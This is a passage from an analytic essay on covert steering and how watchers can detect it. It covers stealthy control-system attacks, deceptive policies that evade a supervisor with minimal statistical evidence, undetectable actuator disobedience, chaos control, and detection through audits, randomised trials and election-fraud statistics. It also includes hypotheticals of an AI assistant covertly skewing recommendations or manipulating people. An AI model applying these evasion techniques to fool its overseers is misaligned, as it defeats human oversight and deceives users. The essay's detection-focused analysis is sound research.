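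This saboteur needs to know only the controller's intended commands. Knowing the state too would not increase the maximum damage, because the saboteur only needs to add noise. Amihood and Cohen's controller depends on information about the state because it steers the system toward particular states.

Staying hidden from any test the watcher might use is a demanding standard, and many earlier calculations assumed one particular test. A classic choice is the chi-squared detector, which adds up the squares of the filter's prediction errors. Suppose an intervener shifts every prediction error by 0.01 standard deviations for a million steps. The sum of the squares rises by about 100, but its natural standard deviation is about 1,400, so this detector would miss the shift. The plain sum of the errors would rise by 10 of its own standard deviations, so a watcher who checked it would detect the shift.

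*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) applies a likelihood-ratio test to the whole path of prediction errors. It then calculates how an intervener should balance the damage it does against the evidence it leaves for this test, whether it fixes its nudges in advance or adapts them to what it observes. In the paper's numerical experiments, these plans outperformed simple rules of thumb.

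### Departing from a supervisor's instructions

An intervener may also have a goal of its own. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) considers an agent whose supervisor has given it a *reference policy*, a rule for choosing its action in each state. The supervisor sees where the agent goes but not which actions it chooses. The agent wants to reach some other place with at least a given probability, and looks for the policy whose distribution of paths has the smallest KL divergence from the one the supervisor expects.

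The smallest example has four states. The prescribed action leads to the agent's target 10% of the time, and another action always leads there. An agent that always takes the second action leaves 2.30 nats of statistical evidence. If it aims to reach the target only 20% of the time, it can take the prescribed action 89% of the time and leave only 0.04 nats.

A larger example has a grid of 20 by 20 squares, on which 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The supervisor's reference policy is to visit a yellow square and then a green one. The agent's hidden goal is a 30% chance of reaching a red square, which the reference policy reaches only three times in 100,000. The best deceptive policy follows the reference policy exactly until the yellow square and then heads for the red one. The random moves could explain where the agent ends up. At the yellow square, the agent tries to go right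 instead of left as instructed, because the reference policy moves down from the squares on the right. The agent can then get closer to the red square by following the reference policy.

This policy leaves 2.975 nats of evidence per journey. The agent couldn't have done much better, because if the supervisor can see an event, any policy that raises its probability from 0.003% to 30% leaves at least 2.51 nats.

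The least detectable policy behaves as the reference policy does when it happens to achieve the agent's goal by chance. Karabag and his colleagues tested this in simulations. In one, based on a map of part of San Francisco, the agent was a patrol that wanted to pass a particular junction while driving like average traffic. They compared the patrol's routes with rare sets of ordinary routes that happened to pass the junction just as often. The patrol routes that minimised KL divergence looked most like these sets.

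The supervisor's choice of instructions can make deviation easier to detect. When Karabag and colleagues replaced the strict reference policy on the large grid with a looser one, which reached the red square 0.7% of the time, the agent's divergence fell from 2.975 to 0.899 nats, making its deviation harder to detect. In the four-state example, the supervisor could do its own job just as well by prescribing a third action that never leads to the agent's target, so a single visit there would prove disobedience.

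The best deceptive policy can be computed efficiently because the problem is convex. Finding the best reference policy is a nonconvex problem that may have several locally best answers. A practical shortcut is to choose the reference policy least likely to reach the agent's target by accident. On a small grid, the shortcut and the full method both gave 0.150 nats, but in another example the shortcut gave 1.22 nats when 1.30 was possible. Both methods require the supervisor to guess the agent's target.

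### Directions the watcher cannot observe

All these limits concern effects that reach the watcher's data. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a controller that sends orders to an actuator, which carries them out. The controller sees every state the system visits but learns the average reward only at the end. Santi, Chen and colleagues prove that the actuator can disobey forever without detection if and only if its disobedience doesn't change the probabilities of moving between states.

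In one example, two actions both lead to the same state 80% of the time, but one earns a reward of 5 and the other 4. If the actuator always substitutes the worse action, the controller loses a million units of reward over a million steps, and the record of states contains no trace of the substitution. The actuator can also blend actions to imitate the one the controller ordered, much as a radio sender can blend signals to imitate silence. But if the only two actions lead to a given state 80% and 20% of the time, any change in how often the actuator uses each one changes how often the system visits that state, and the controller will eventually notice.

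When a deviation is detectable, the evidence for it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Santi and colleagues suggest that a controller should consider more than reward when choosing a policy, because one with a slightly lower reward may be safer if hard-to-detect deviations from it do less harm.

Control theorists have long known a version of this for systems without noise. If a watcher sees only the sum of two quantities, an intervener can raise one and lower the other by the same amount, and the difference between them can grow to any size while the sum stays the same. More generally, an input can sometimes move a system while its measured output stays at zero. Engineers call these hidden motions *zero dynamics*. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* excludes them by assumption, which is one reason it can prove that a strictly stealthy attack does no damage.

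Falsifying measurements can hide steering that would otherwise be detectable. In Zhou and Hu's model, the intervener can disturb both the state and the sensor. The evidence depends only on the sum of the sensor's bias and the visible part of the error in the controller's estimate. If they cancel at every moment, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 while the true state goes wherever the intervener pushes it. To detect this, the watcher would need a measurement that the intervener can't falsify.

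Statistics therefore set no limit on the hidden effect in directions the watcher can't observe, while in observed directions the limit holds with or without feedback. Many directions fall between the two because a little of the effect leaks into the data. Suppose one thousandth of a hidden shift appears in every reading, the readings are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the intervener accepts 0.125 nats. The intervener can then hide a shift of 50 from a watcher with 100 readings, 5 from one with 10,000, and 0.5 from one with a million. If nothing leaks, more readings of the same kind don't help the watcher.

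## Does chaos let an undetectable nudge have a large effect?

In an unstable system of the kind Amihood and Cohen studied, small disturbances grow without limit. A chaotic system also amplifies them, but stays within bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic, nonlinear and aperiodic, with sensitive dependence on their starting state. In a deterministic system, the present state fixes the future exactly, and an aperiodic system never settles into a repeating cycle.

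The standard example is a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables, which change at the rates

- 10(*y* − *x*) for *x*,
- *x*(28 − *z*) − *y* for *y*,
- *xy* − 8*z*/3 for *z*.

The state loops around one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times. A plot of its path looks like a butterfly's wings.

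If two copies of a chaotic system start very close together, the distance between them grows on average as exp(*λt*), where *t* is time and *λ* is the *Lyapunov exponent* (not the intruder's caution, also written *λ* earlier). For Lorenz's system, *λ* is about 0.906 per time unit. A loop takes about 0.75 time units, so a small difference roughly doubles with every loop and grows about 800,000-fold in 20 loops.

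This looks ideal for a covert intervener. However small the nudge, the system itself would eventually turn it into a large effect.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating paths, called unstable periodic orbits, but doesn't stay on them because small deviations grow. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a system on one of these orbits:

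1. Record the system's behaviour, choose an orbit, and measure how deviations from it grow or shrink.
2. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
3. Slightly adjust one of the system's parameters, so that the next pass lands where deviations shrink.
4. Repeat the correction at each pass.

The adjustments can be small because the orbit already exists, but smaller adjustments require a longer wait. In the paper's numerical example, reducing the largest permitted adjustment by a factor of ten makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Random noise can also push the system off the orbit, after which the controller has to wait again.

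The method works outside computers too. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successful experiments with a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. Caltech lecture notes from 2000, also called *Controlling Chaos*, point out that keeping the system near the orbit is an ordinary control problem, so chaos helps mainly by bringing the system there.

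A controller can also use chaos to reach a target sooner. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990), Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke chose a small nudge that chaos would amplify enough to carry the system to a target, and found that this still worked with a little noise or a slightly wrong model. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues confirmed the method in a physical experiment in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992). *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) reports one simulated case in which the system reached its target in about 10 time units, when it would normally take about 10 billion.

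Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller with only noisy measurements could keep a simulated Lorenz system in one wing of the attractor. Every eight time steps, the controller received readings of the three variables, each with a typical error of 1.41. It combined these readings with its own forecasts to estimate the state to within about 0.32. It then ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates. If any of them switched wings, the controller chose the direction of its next seven nudges from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

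The table shows how many of 40 runs stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps (about 107 loops) when the controller looked four loops ahead.

| Size of each nudge | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

A nudge of 0.03 is about a tenth of the error in the estimated state and 2% of the error in a single reading. The small nudges worked by accumulating. When Miyoshi and Sun left out those that had failed to prevent a predicted switch, control became much less reliable. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops rarely gave enough warning.

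Later papers have extended the result. Sawada achieved the same control with smaller nudges, and found that looking further ahead reduces the nudge size needed (*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, 2024). Sun, Miyoshi and Richard prevented extreme events in a larger model with incomplete and imperfect measurements (*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, 2023). Salles, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the two-wing experiment with a neural network estimating the state, and control worked about as well or better (*Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime*, 2026).

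None of these controllers was designed to avoid detection, and an observer could easily have detected Miyoshi and Sun's. An uncontrolled Lorenz system switches wings after about 2.3 loops on average, so one that stays on the same wing for 107 loops is clearly being controlled. With nudges of 0.05, the state also moved only about 60% as far per step as usual.

A nudge can be detectable even when it is smaller than the random disturbances. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a version of Lorenz's system that would normally stop behaving chaotically and settle down. Nudges of at most 0.055 kept it chaotic despite disturbances of up to 0.080. An observer who knew that the system should settle could detect the influence by waiting long enough to see that it hadn't.

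### Simulated weather

*Taming the Butterfly* (2026), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes how Miyoshi hopes to apply this to the weather. Forecasters already use observations to keep a computer model close to the real atmosphere. Miyoshi proposes doing the reverse, using small interventions to keep the real atmosphere close to a chosen simulation, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage.

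The most realistic test so far uses a simulated tropical cyclone. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) had a controller remove water vapour from the air near the sea surface once an hour for 72 hours. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings that confined the interventions to smaller and smaller areas, and the storm weakened in all but the most restrictive one. The controller could act on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean had found that about 100,000 would be necessary.

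These interventions covered a small area but were strong. They removed about 0.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25–50%. The controller's simulated instruments measured water vapour to within 0.01 grams per kilogram, so a watcher with the same instruments could have detected the change. Real instruments are far sparser and less accurate, which would hinder both the watcher and the controller. Sawada and colleagues did not estimate how often the method would succeed, and they do not claim that anyone can yet control real cyclones.

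*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for ways to change rainfall by altering the inputs of AI weather models, which take much less computation to run than physical simulations. But a change that alters an AI model's forecast might not have the same effect on real rain.

Controlling a small region raises another difficulty. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, points out that forecasters correct their models all over the globe, which nobody can do to the real atmosphere. If a controller acts only in one region, differences from the chosen simulation keep growing elsewhere and flow in. Sawada estimates that control lasts for about

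(1/*λ*) × ln[(*γ* + *λ*) × initial difference inside / (*b* × initial difference outside)],

where *γ* is how fast the controller removes differences inside the region and *b* is how strongly the outside affects it. Because of the logarithm, much stronger control lasts only a little longer.

Sawada tested this on 100 pairs of simulated trajectories in a simpler chaotic system. Strong enough controls spread over the whole area kept the two trajectories in each pair close together, but the same controls in a small region worked only briefly. They worked for longer when the desired trajectory differed from the natural one mainly inside that region. A weather controller would therefore have to keep choosing new targets close to what the atmosphere was about to do on its own.

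### How far ahead can an intervener aim?

The intervener's own errors also grow exponentially. Suppose it knows the state to within *ε* and wants an effect of size *Δ*. The error reaches *Δ* when *ε* × exp(*λT*) = *Δ*, so the intervener can aim at most

*T* = ln(*Δ*/*ε*)/*λ*

ahead. In Lorenz's system the centres of the two wings are 24 units apart. The table shows the horizon for a desired effect of 10 units.

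| Error in the estimated state | Horizon (time units) | Horizon (loops) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.032 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 0.0032 | 8.9 | 12 |
| 0.00000032 | 19 | 25 |

Making the measurements a million times as accurate extends the horizon from 5 loops to only 25. These figures are rough because errors grow faster in some parts of the butterfly than in others.

A single nudge of 0.05 would take about 8 loops to grow to 10 units. But with an error of 0.32, the intervener can predict only 5 loops ahead, so it can't tell what effect the nudge would have by then. The abstract of Miyoshi's *A duality principle for chaotic systems* describes it as an apparent paradox that a small disturbance makes a large difference only after the predictable period has ended. Miyoshi and Sun's controller avoided this problem by nudging repeatedly. Seven nudges of 0.05 in about the same direction add up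 to 0.35, slightly more than the error, and the controller took new measurements before nudging again.

The formula assumes a perfect model. According to NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, model error limits the horizon however accurate the measurements are. Turbulent fluids may have such a limit even with a perfect model, because small eddies amplify errors faster than large eddies do. *The real butterfly effect* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a growth rate that depends on the size of the error instead of a single Lyapunov exponent.

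Measurement noise that hides a nudge from the watcher also hides the state from an intervener with similar instruments, so the intervener gains an advantage only if it measures better. In Lorenz's system, uncertainty about the state doubles roughly once per loop. An intervener whose estimate is 1,000 times as accurate as the watcher's can therefore predict about 10 loops further ahead, and can use nudges far too small for the watcher to measure. It also has to keep measuring, because by the reasoning behind Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, it needs about one new bit of information per loop to keep its uncertainty from growing.

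### Chaos amplifies the noise too

Many real systems also receive continual random disturbances, and chaos amplifies these along with the nudge. Suppose a system doubles any deviation at each step and then adds a random shock with standard deviation 1. The intervener adds 0.1 to the first shock only.

| Steps | Effect of the nudge | Natural standard deviation | Effect in natural standard deviations |
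|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 51 | 591 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 52,000 | 605,000 | 0.09 |

After 20 steps, the effect is over 500,000 times as large as the nudge, but the natural fluctuations have grown even more. The nudge leaves 0.005 nats of evidence, so by Dechant and Sasa's fluctuation-response inequality, no plan with the same divergence can shift the average by more than 0.1 natural standard deviations, however much the system amplifies the nudge. If the intervener only wants the final value to be positive, it can raise the probability from 50% to at most 55%, by the total variation limit.

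Chaos still helps an intervener who cares about the absolute size of the effect. As with common shocks, larger natural fluctuations can hide a larger shift. If chaos makes a storm's path vary by hundreds of kilometres, a nudge of a tenth of a standard deviation moves the average path by tens of kilometres. But that shift only slightly raises the chance that the storm misses a particular city.

The doubling system models only the early stages, because a chaotic system can't move outside its bounds. Once noise has spread a chaotic system's possible states over its whole normal range, an early nudge no longer changes the average.

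### Changing what happens without changing the odds

A butterfly's wingbeat might decide whether a particular storm occurs next year. But if nobody can foresee its effect, the wingbeat is as likely to cause a storm as to prevent one. It changes the course of the weather without changing the probability of a storm on any given day. Such a nudge can't be detected in the weather record, but it also gives nobody leverage over the weather.

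To gain leverage, an intervener has to choose its nudges using a forecast that stays accurate until the outcome occurs. Suppose it measures a nearly noiseless chaotic system well enough to decide an evenly balanced event. The nudges may be far too small for anyone to measure, and the outcome may be the only evidence. One success would then prove little, since it had an even chance of happening anyway, but a long run of successes would be strong evidence of intervention.

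Chaos can therefore remove the evidence a large push would leave, but not the evidence in the outcomes. An intervener gains most from chaos when a few unpredictable events matter a lot, the intervener can measure the system much better than the watcher can, and little new noise arrives between the nudge and the outcome.

### Would a superintelligence be able to steer chaos?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits even an AI with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Quantum physics prevents perfect measurement, and measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so better measurement extends the forecast only logarithmically. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over a long period.

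They say a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do, even when it can't predict individual events. But they add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Several readers replied that an AI wouldn't need long forecasts. People cope with the weather by preparing for whatever happens, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control. One commenter argued that an AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't require impossible predictions. Another called chaotic systems "steerable systems" because someone who knows the state and the rules precisely enough can control them with very weak influence. When a critic objected that nobody can control more than they can predict, this second commenter answered that with continual small corrections, finite precision is enough to control the system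 indefinitely.

Miyoshi and Sun's experiment supports this reply. Their controller usually kept Lorenz's system in one wing for 107 loops, even though it could not have predicted the system's path that far ahead. The limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit feedback control in the same way.

However, feedback control requires continual access. One commenter pointed out that a controller can no longer steer a chaotic system after losing contact with it, and suggested that if human minds are chaotic in this way, a nature retreat might clear a manipulative AI's influence. The commenter also noted that other people intervene too, and can cancel a small push before it grows. Continual access also raises the risk that covert steering will be detected, because every correction gives the watcher another chance to collect evidence.

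Chaos also gives people little protection against manipulation that doesn't need precise predictions. As another reader objected, people manipulate one another all the time without predicting anyone's exact thoughts. An AI that makes a purchase 5% more likely doesn't need to know what any particular customer will do.

### Are societies chaotic?

Nobody knows whether societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Estimating a Lyapunov exponent from data requires a long, accurate record of a system whose rules stay the same. Social records are short and noisy, and laws, technology and habits change. Random outside shocks can also produce data that look much like chaos. The answer is unclear even for a single brain. Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but consider it an open question whether the brain as a whole does.

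Economists and mathematicians have built chaotic models of the economy. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) describes a model of business cycles in which one chaotic equation drives other parts. Stabilising that equation by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method also stabilises the parts that depend on it. This shows that small nudges could control an economy that worked like the model, but not that any real economy works that way.

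Small causes can have large social effects without chaos. A single vote can decide an otherwise tied election because the rules set a threshold, even if small differences don't normally grow. Many small differences fade, as the effect of one extra customer on a restaurant's sales probably would.

To use chaos in a society, an intervener would need to know which small differences grow, how fast, and in whose favour. Nobody has shown that they can measure a society well enough to find this out. The fluctuation-response inequality holds whether or not societies are chaotic, but a watcher who uses it needs to know how much the outcome normally varies, which is hard to estimate for rare events such as wars or financial crises.

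## Is the intervention or its effect easier to detect?

When a chaotic system amplifies a nudge too small to measure, the outcome may be the only evidence left. In most systems, though, a watcher can examine either what the intervener did or what happened afterwards. An accusation of covert steering usually combines three claims:

- somebody intervened,
- the outcome was abnormal,
- the intervention caused the outcome.

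Proving that someone intervened, that an outcome changed, or that the intervention caused the change often leaves the other two unproven. If somebody tampered with the restaurant assistant's training data, the tampering may not have worked. If chain A has record sales, it may have a better menu. Even if the tampering and the record sales both happened, the menu may still explain the sales.

Even when steering clearly had an effect, individual answers are hard to attribute to it. Suppose the assistant again sets one answer in five to A, so that 60% of all answers are A. Half of the answers it set would have been A anyway, so only one A answer in six is due to the steering, and nobody can tell from the answers which ones those are.

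### The data-processing inequality

The assistant can affect restaurant sales only through its answers. Once the answers are fixed, customers behave the same way whether or not the assistant was honest. The data-processing inequality, which also underlies Bostock's proposal for limiting an AI's impact, therefore applies:

KL divergence of the effect ≤ KL divergence of the complete record of the channel.

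The channel here is the assistant's answers, and the effect is the sales. The inequality follows from calculating the divergence of the answers and sales together in two ways. This joint divergence equals the divergence of the answers, because the sales add nothing once the answers are known. It also equals the divergence of the sales plus whatever the answers add once the sales are known, which can't be negative. The divergence of the sales therefore can't exceed that of the answers.

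Suppose the assistant gives 500 more A answers than usual out of a million, a shift of one natural standard deviation. Each customer follows the advice 20% of the time and otherwise chooses by coin toss, so chain A gains 100 customers, or 0.2 natural standard deviations. The answers provide 0.5 nats of evidence of steering, and the sales provide 0.02. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor has a 26% chance of detecting the steering from all the answers and a 7% chance from all the sales. Adding the sales data to the answers doesn't improve the auditor's chances.

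The inequality assumes that the record is complete and that the intervener uses no other channel. If the intervener also pays taxi drivers to recommend A, the sales may contain evidence that isn't in the answers.

### When the effect is the better place to look

Auditors rarely have a complete record of the channel. Suppose the auditor can read only one conversation in 10,000 but can see all the restaurants' sales. The 100 answers it reads provide 0.00005 nats of evidence, while the sales still provide 0.02, or 400 times as much.

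The effect can also be better evidence than the intervention when the system amplifies the nudge above the watcher's measurement error. An example is the doubling system from the previous section without the random shocks, where the starting state naturally varies by 0.001, the intervener shifts it by 0.01, and the watcher's instrument has a typical error of 1.

| What the watcher measures | Shift | Standard deviation of the reading | Shift in standard deviations |
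|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, perfect instrument | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Starting state, real instrument | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| State after 10 steps, real instrument | 10.2 | 1.43 | 7.2 |

With the real instrument, the watcher can detect practically nothing at the start but can hardly miss the shift after ten steps. The inequality still holds, because a perfect reading of the starting state would have been even stronger evidence. Large random shocks would remove much of the watcher's advantage.

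### Cloud seeding

With cloud seeding, people usually know about the intervention and argue about the effect. Seeders release particles, usually silver iodide, on which water droplets in a cold cloud can freeze and grow into snow. According to *Weather Modification* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, anyone who seeds clouds in the United States must notify the weather agency NOAA, which must keep a public record. The report recommends stronger oversight to make that record reliable.

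Wyoming ran a randomised trial over two mountain ranges from 2008 to 2013. For each suitable storm, the experimenters seeded one range, chosen at random, and used the other for comparison. High Country News reports that 154 storms were cold enough, but only 118 of them developed enough moisture. *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program (WWMPP)*, a summary of the project, gives the main result as 3% more precipitation with seeding (a ratio of 1.03, p = 0.28). Chance alone would quite often produce a difference that large.

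Computer models of the same mountains gave an increase of 10–15%. The trial neither confirmed this nor showed that seeding does nothing. If the true increase were 3%, an experiment of this kind would need very roughly 600 to 2,100 storms to have an 80% chance of detecting it, depending on whether the p-value was two-sided or one-sided. At Wyoming's rate, that would take 30 to 110 winters.

In 2017, researchers on the SNOWIE project in Idaho used radar and snow gauges to look for the snow that seeding had produced, rather than comparing average snowfall. They could isolate it in three cases. Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues report in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (2020) that the gauges recorded between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres of extra precipitation as the seeded snow passed over them. The total water ranged from about 120,000 cubic metres after 20 minutes of seeding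 to 340,000 after 24 minutes.

These amounts are tiny compared with the variation between storms, but little else was falling at the time. UCAR's *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall* reports that in one case, seeding added about a tenth of a millimetre to minimal natural snowfall. The effects of 18 other attempts were harder to detect, and some may have failed. The three clear cases show that seeding can make snow, but not how much it adds over a winter.

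GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) found estimates of additional precipitation ranging from 0% to 20%. In some of the studies it reviewed, the effect was "not distinguishable from zero" (quoted in The National, 2025). Karen Howard, who directed the review, told the Arizona Daily Star that researchers need to find two very similar clouds and seed only one, which is expensive.

People can also blame a known intervention for something it didn't do. In July 2025, floods in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 130 people. Many people online blamed a company called Rainmaker, which had seeded two clouds more than 100 miles away two days earlier. Meteorologists saw no plausible connection. The company had released about 70 grams of silver iodide, and the two clouds had broken up within hours. The storm that caused the floods drew much of its moisture from the remains of a tropical storm.

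The amounts of water also differ. Rainfall of 250 millimetres over 2,500 square kilometres would be about 900 times the combined total from the three SNOWIE cases. Summer storms differ from winter clouds, but hardly enough to explain a difference that large. Because the seeding was on public record, people had somebody to blame, but meteorologists also had the times, places and quantities they needed to reject the accusation.

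A secret attempt to cool the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere would also be easier to detect at its source. Suppose it lowered the average global temperature by 0.05 °C. That average varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year. Even if each year's variation were independent and the warming trend were known exactly, a watcher would need about 25 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the cooling with a 5% false-alarm rate. By a rough estimate, the programme would have to double the particles normally present when no large volcano has erupted recently. Satellites and ground-based lasers routinely measure those particles. The watcher would still have to rule out a volcano, but that is much easier than ruling out every other cause of a slightly cooler decade.

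### Advertising

Advertisers know when and where they ran their ads, but they often can't tell whether the ads worked. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median campaign reached over a million people.

They illustrate the difficulty with a typical retail campaign. It costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales over the two weeks are $7 per person, so this is a 5% increase. But the standard deviation between people is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

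With 200,000 people, half of whom see the ads, the experiment would miss this effect 74% of the time. With two million people, it would detect the effect about 95% of the time. But this only shows that the ads did something. Advertisers also want to know whether they made money, which is much harder to determine:

- Ten of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish ads that had no effect from ads that broke even.
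- Three could reliably distinguish ads that broke even from ads that returned 50%.
- None could reliably distinguish a return of 0% from one of 10%. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times as large, and the median experiment for a financial firm 1,241 times.

The median 95% confidence interval for the return on advertising was about 100 percentage points wide, so an estimate of 20% would be consistent with anything from a 30% loss to a 70% gain. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than ten million person-weeks, where one person-week is one person's purchases for one week.

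Firms can't avoid the problem by comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't. In Lewis and Rao's example, an ad costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra customer, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the firm targets people who are already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, the difference due to targeting is 600 times the ad's effect. The president of the data company comScore used this sort of comparison to report a 300% improvement, which Lewis and Rao consider implausible given how little ads cost.

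Someone secretly trying to influence purchases would have the same difficulty. The effect could be worth a lot of money in total and still be too small for them to measure, which would make the method hard to improve.

### Randomised comparison

The advertising experiments would have been even less informative without a comparison group. Suppose holidays, weather and economic news give a retailer's total fortnightly sales a standard deviation of 10%. A campaign that raises sales by 5% then shifts the total by only half a standard deviation, even with a hundred million customers, because these shocks affect many customers at once.

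If a coin toss decides who sees the ads, a holiday affects both groups alike. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels that effect and leaves mainly the independent variation between customers, which matters less as the groups grow. With a million people in each group, the same 5% increase is 3.3 standard deviations. Randomisation also prevents targeting from distorting the result, because only chance can make the groups differ beforehand.

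Someone has to be able to withhold the intervention from the comparison group. An advertiser can choose not to show an ad, but an auditor who suspects covert steering usually can't withhold it, because the intervener decides whom to steer and has no reason to cooperate. If the steering reaches everyone, the auditor has no unaffected group for comparison.

Instead, the auditor can sometimes randomise something that blocks the intervention. It could give a trusted assistant to some customers, chosen at random, and see whether fewer of them go to A. Enikolopov and colleagues similarly sent observers to randomly chosen polling stations in Moscow during Russia's 2011 parliamentary election. The ruling party, United Russia, received about 36% of the vote at stations with observers and 47% elsewhere. Because the stations were chosen at random and the observers could affect only the count, the difference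 is evidence that fraud added at least 11 percentage points. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) point out in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* that such field experiments have covered only a single city.

### Election returns

Where nobody sent observers at random, researchers have to infer fraud from the published results. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) therefore distinguishes an anomaly (a departure from expected voting behaviour) from falsification, which is a crime. An analyst can find an anomaly without knowing its cause, but has to assume what normal voting looks like.

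One method compares turnout with the winner's share of the vote. Stuffing a ballot box with votes for one party raises both. Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, built a model of this for elections in a dozen or so countries:

1. Draw each district's honest turnout and vote share from bell curves fitted to the main cluster of results.
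2. In a fraction of districts, give the winner some of the votes of non-voters and opposition supporters.
3. In another fraction, give the winner almost all of them.
4. Find the two fractions that best reproduce the published results.

| Election | Districts with some added votes | Districts with almost all votes added |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia, 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
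| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

Honest elections can also produce odd patterns. In Canada, the winning Conservatives received 16.5% of the vote in Quebec but over 40% in most other provinces, so the results formed two clusters. In Finland, one party's energetic campaign brought out more voters in most of the country, which can link turnout to vote share without any fraud. Klimek and colleagues accept that such differences could affect their estimate of how many districts had some added votes, but argue that they can't explain districts where nearly everybody voted, nearly all for the same party. In Russia's 2011 election, about 3,000 districts near full turnout reported 100% for United Russia.

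Kobak and colleagues looked for an excess of whole-number percentages, which honest voting would be even less likely to produce. An official who invents a result may choose a round figure such as 75% or 80%. The researchers counted the polling stations that reported turnout or the leader's share within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. About 19% of stations should do so by chance, and the researchers ran 10,000 simulations to calculate the expected number more exactly.

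The count was normal in 2000 and 2003, but in every federal election from 2004 to 2012 it exceeded the highest of the 10,000 simulated values. The excess was usually around 1,000 stations, and in 2008 it was nearly 2,000. The natural standard deviation is about 120 stations, so even an excess of 1,000 is about 8 standard deviations.

They also checked several innocent explanations:

- Tired officials might round the number of ballots. But the official forms contain only counts, and a whole percentage usually requires a count that isn't round. Leaving out stations with round counts hardly changed the result.
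- Dividing small whole numbers can produce simple fractions, but the simulations included the same divisions.
- Families may vote alike, but simulations with clusters of up to ten voters showed no excess.
- Spain, Germany and Poland had no such anomaly, and neither did half-percentages such as 75.5% in Russia.

The excess of round percentages came mostly from 15 regions, which also had the strongest signs of ballot stuffing. This evidence comes from how officials reached the result, not from the result itself. Somebody who added the same number of votes but avoided round percentages would leave no such trace. For the same reason, the method can't show how many votes were false, as Kobak and colleagues acknowledge.

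Estimating that number requires stronger assumptions. *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011* (Neretin, 2012) argued that statistics could prove falsification of at least about 1% in the 2011 election, and that proofs of larger claims were mistaken because they depended on uncertain assumptions about society. The field experiment, which didn't rely on such assumptions, suggests that the true figure was much higher, at least in Moscow.

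The same issue arises with Russia's election of September 2026. Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, estimated that 18 million of the party's 30 million paper votes might be false, and that its real share was about 35% instead of the declared 58%. A Bulgarian report, *Методика на изборни измами* (2026), explains that the estimate assumes a party's share wouldn't rise with turnout unless there was fraud. If United Russia's supporters were more common where turnout is higher, the method would count some honest votes as false. But that can't explain why, as the report also describes, unusually many polling stations reported a turnout of exactly 30% on the first day of voting, 40% on the second and 85% on the third.

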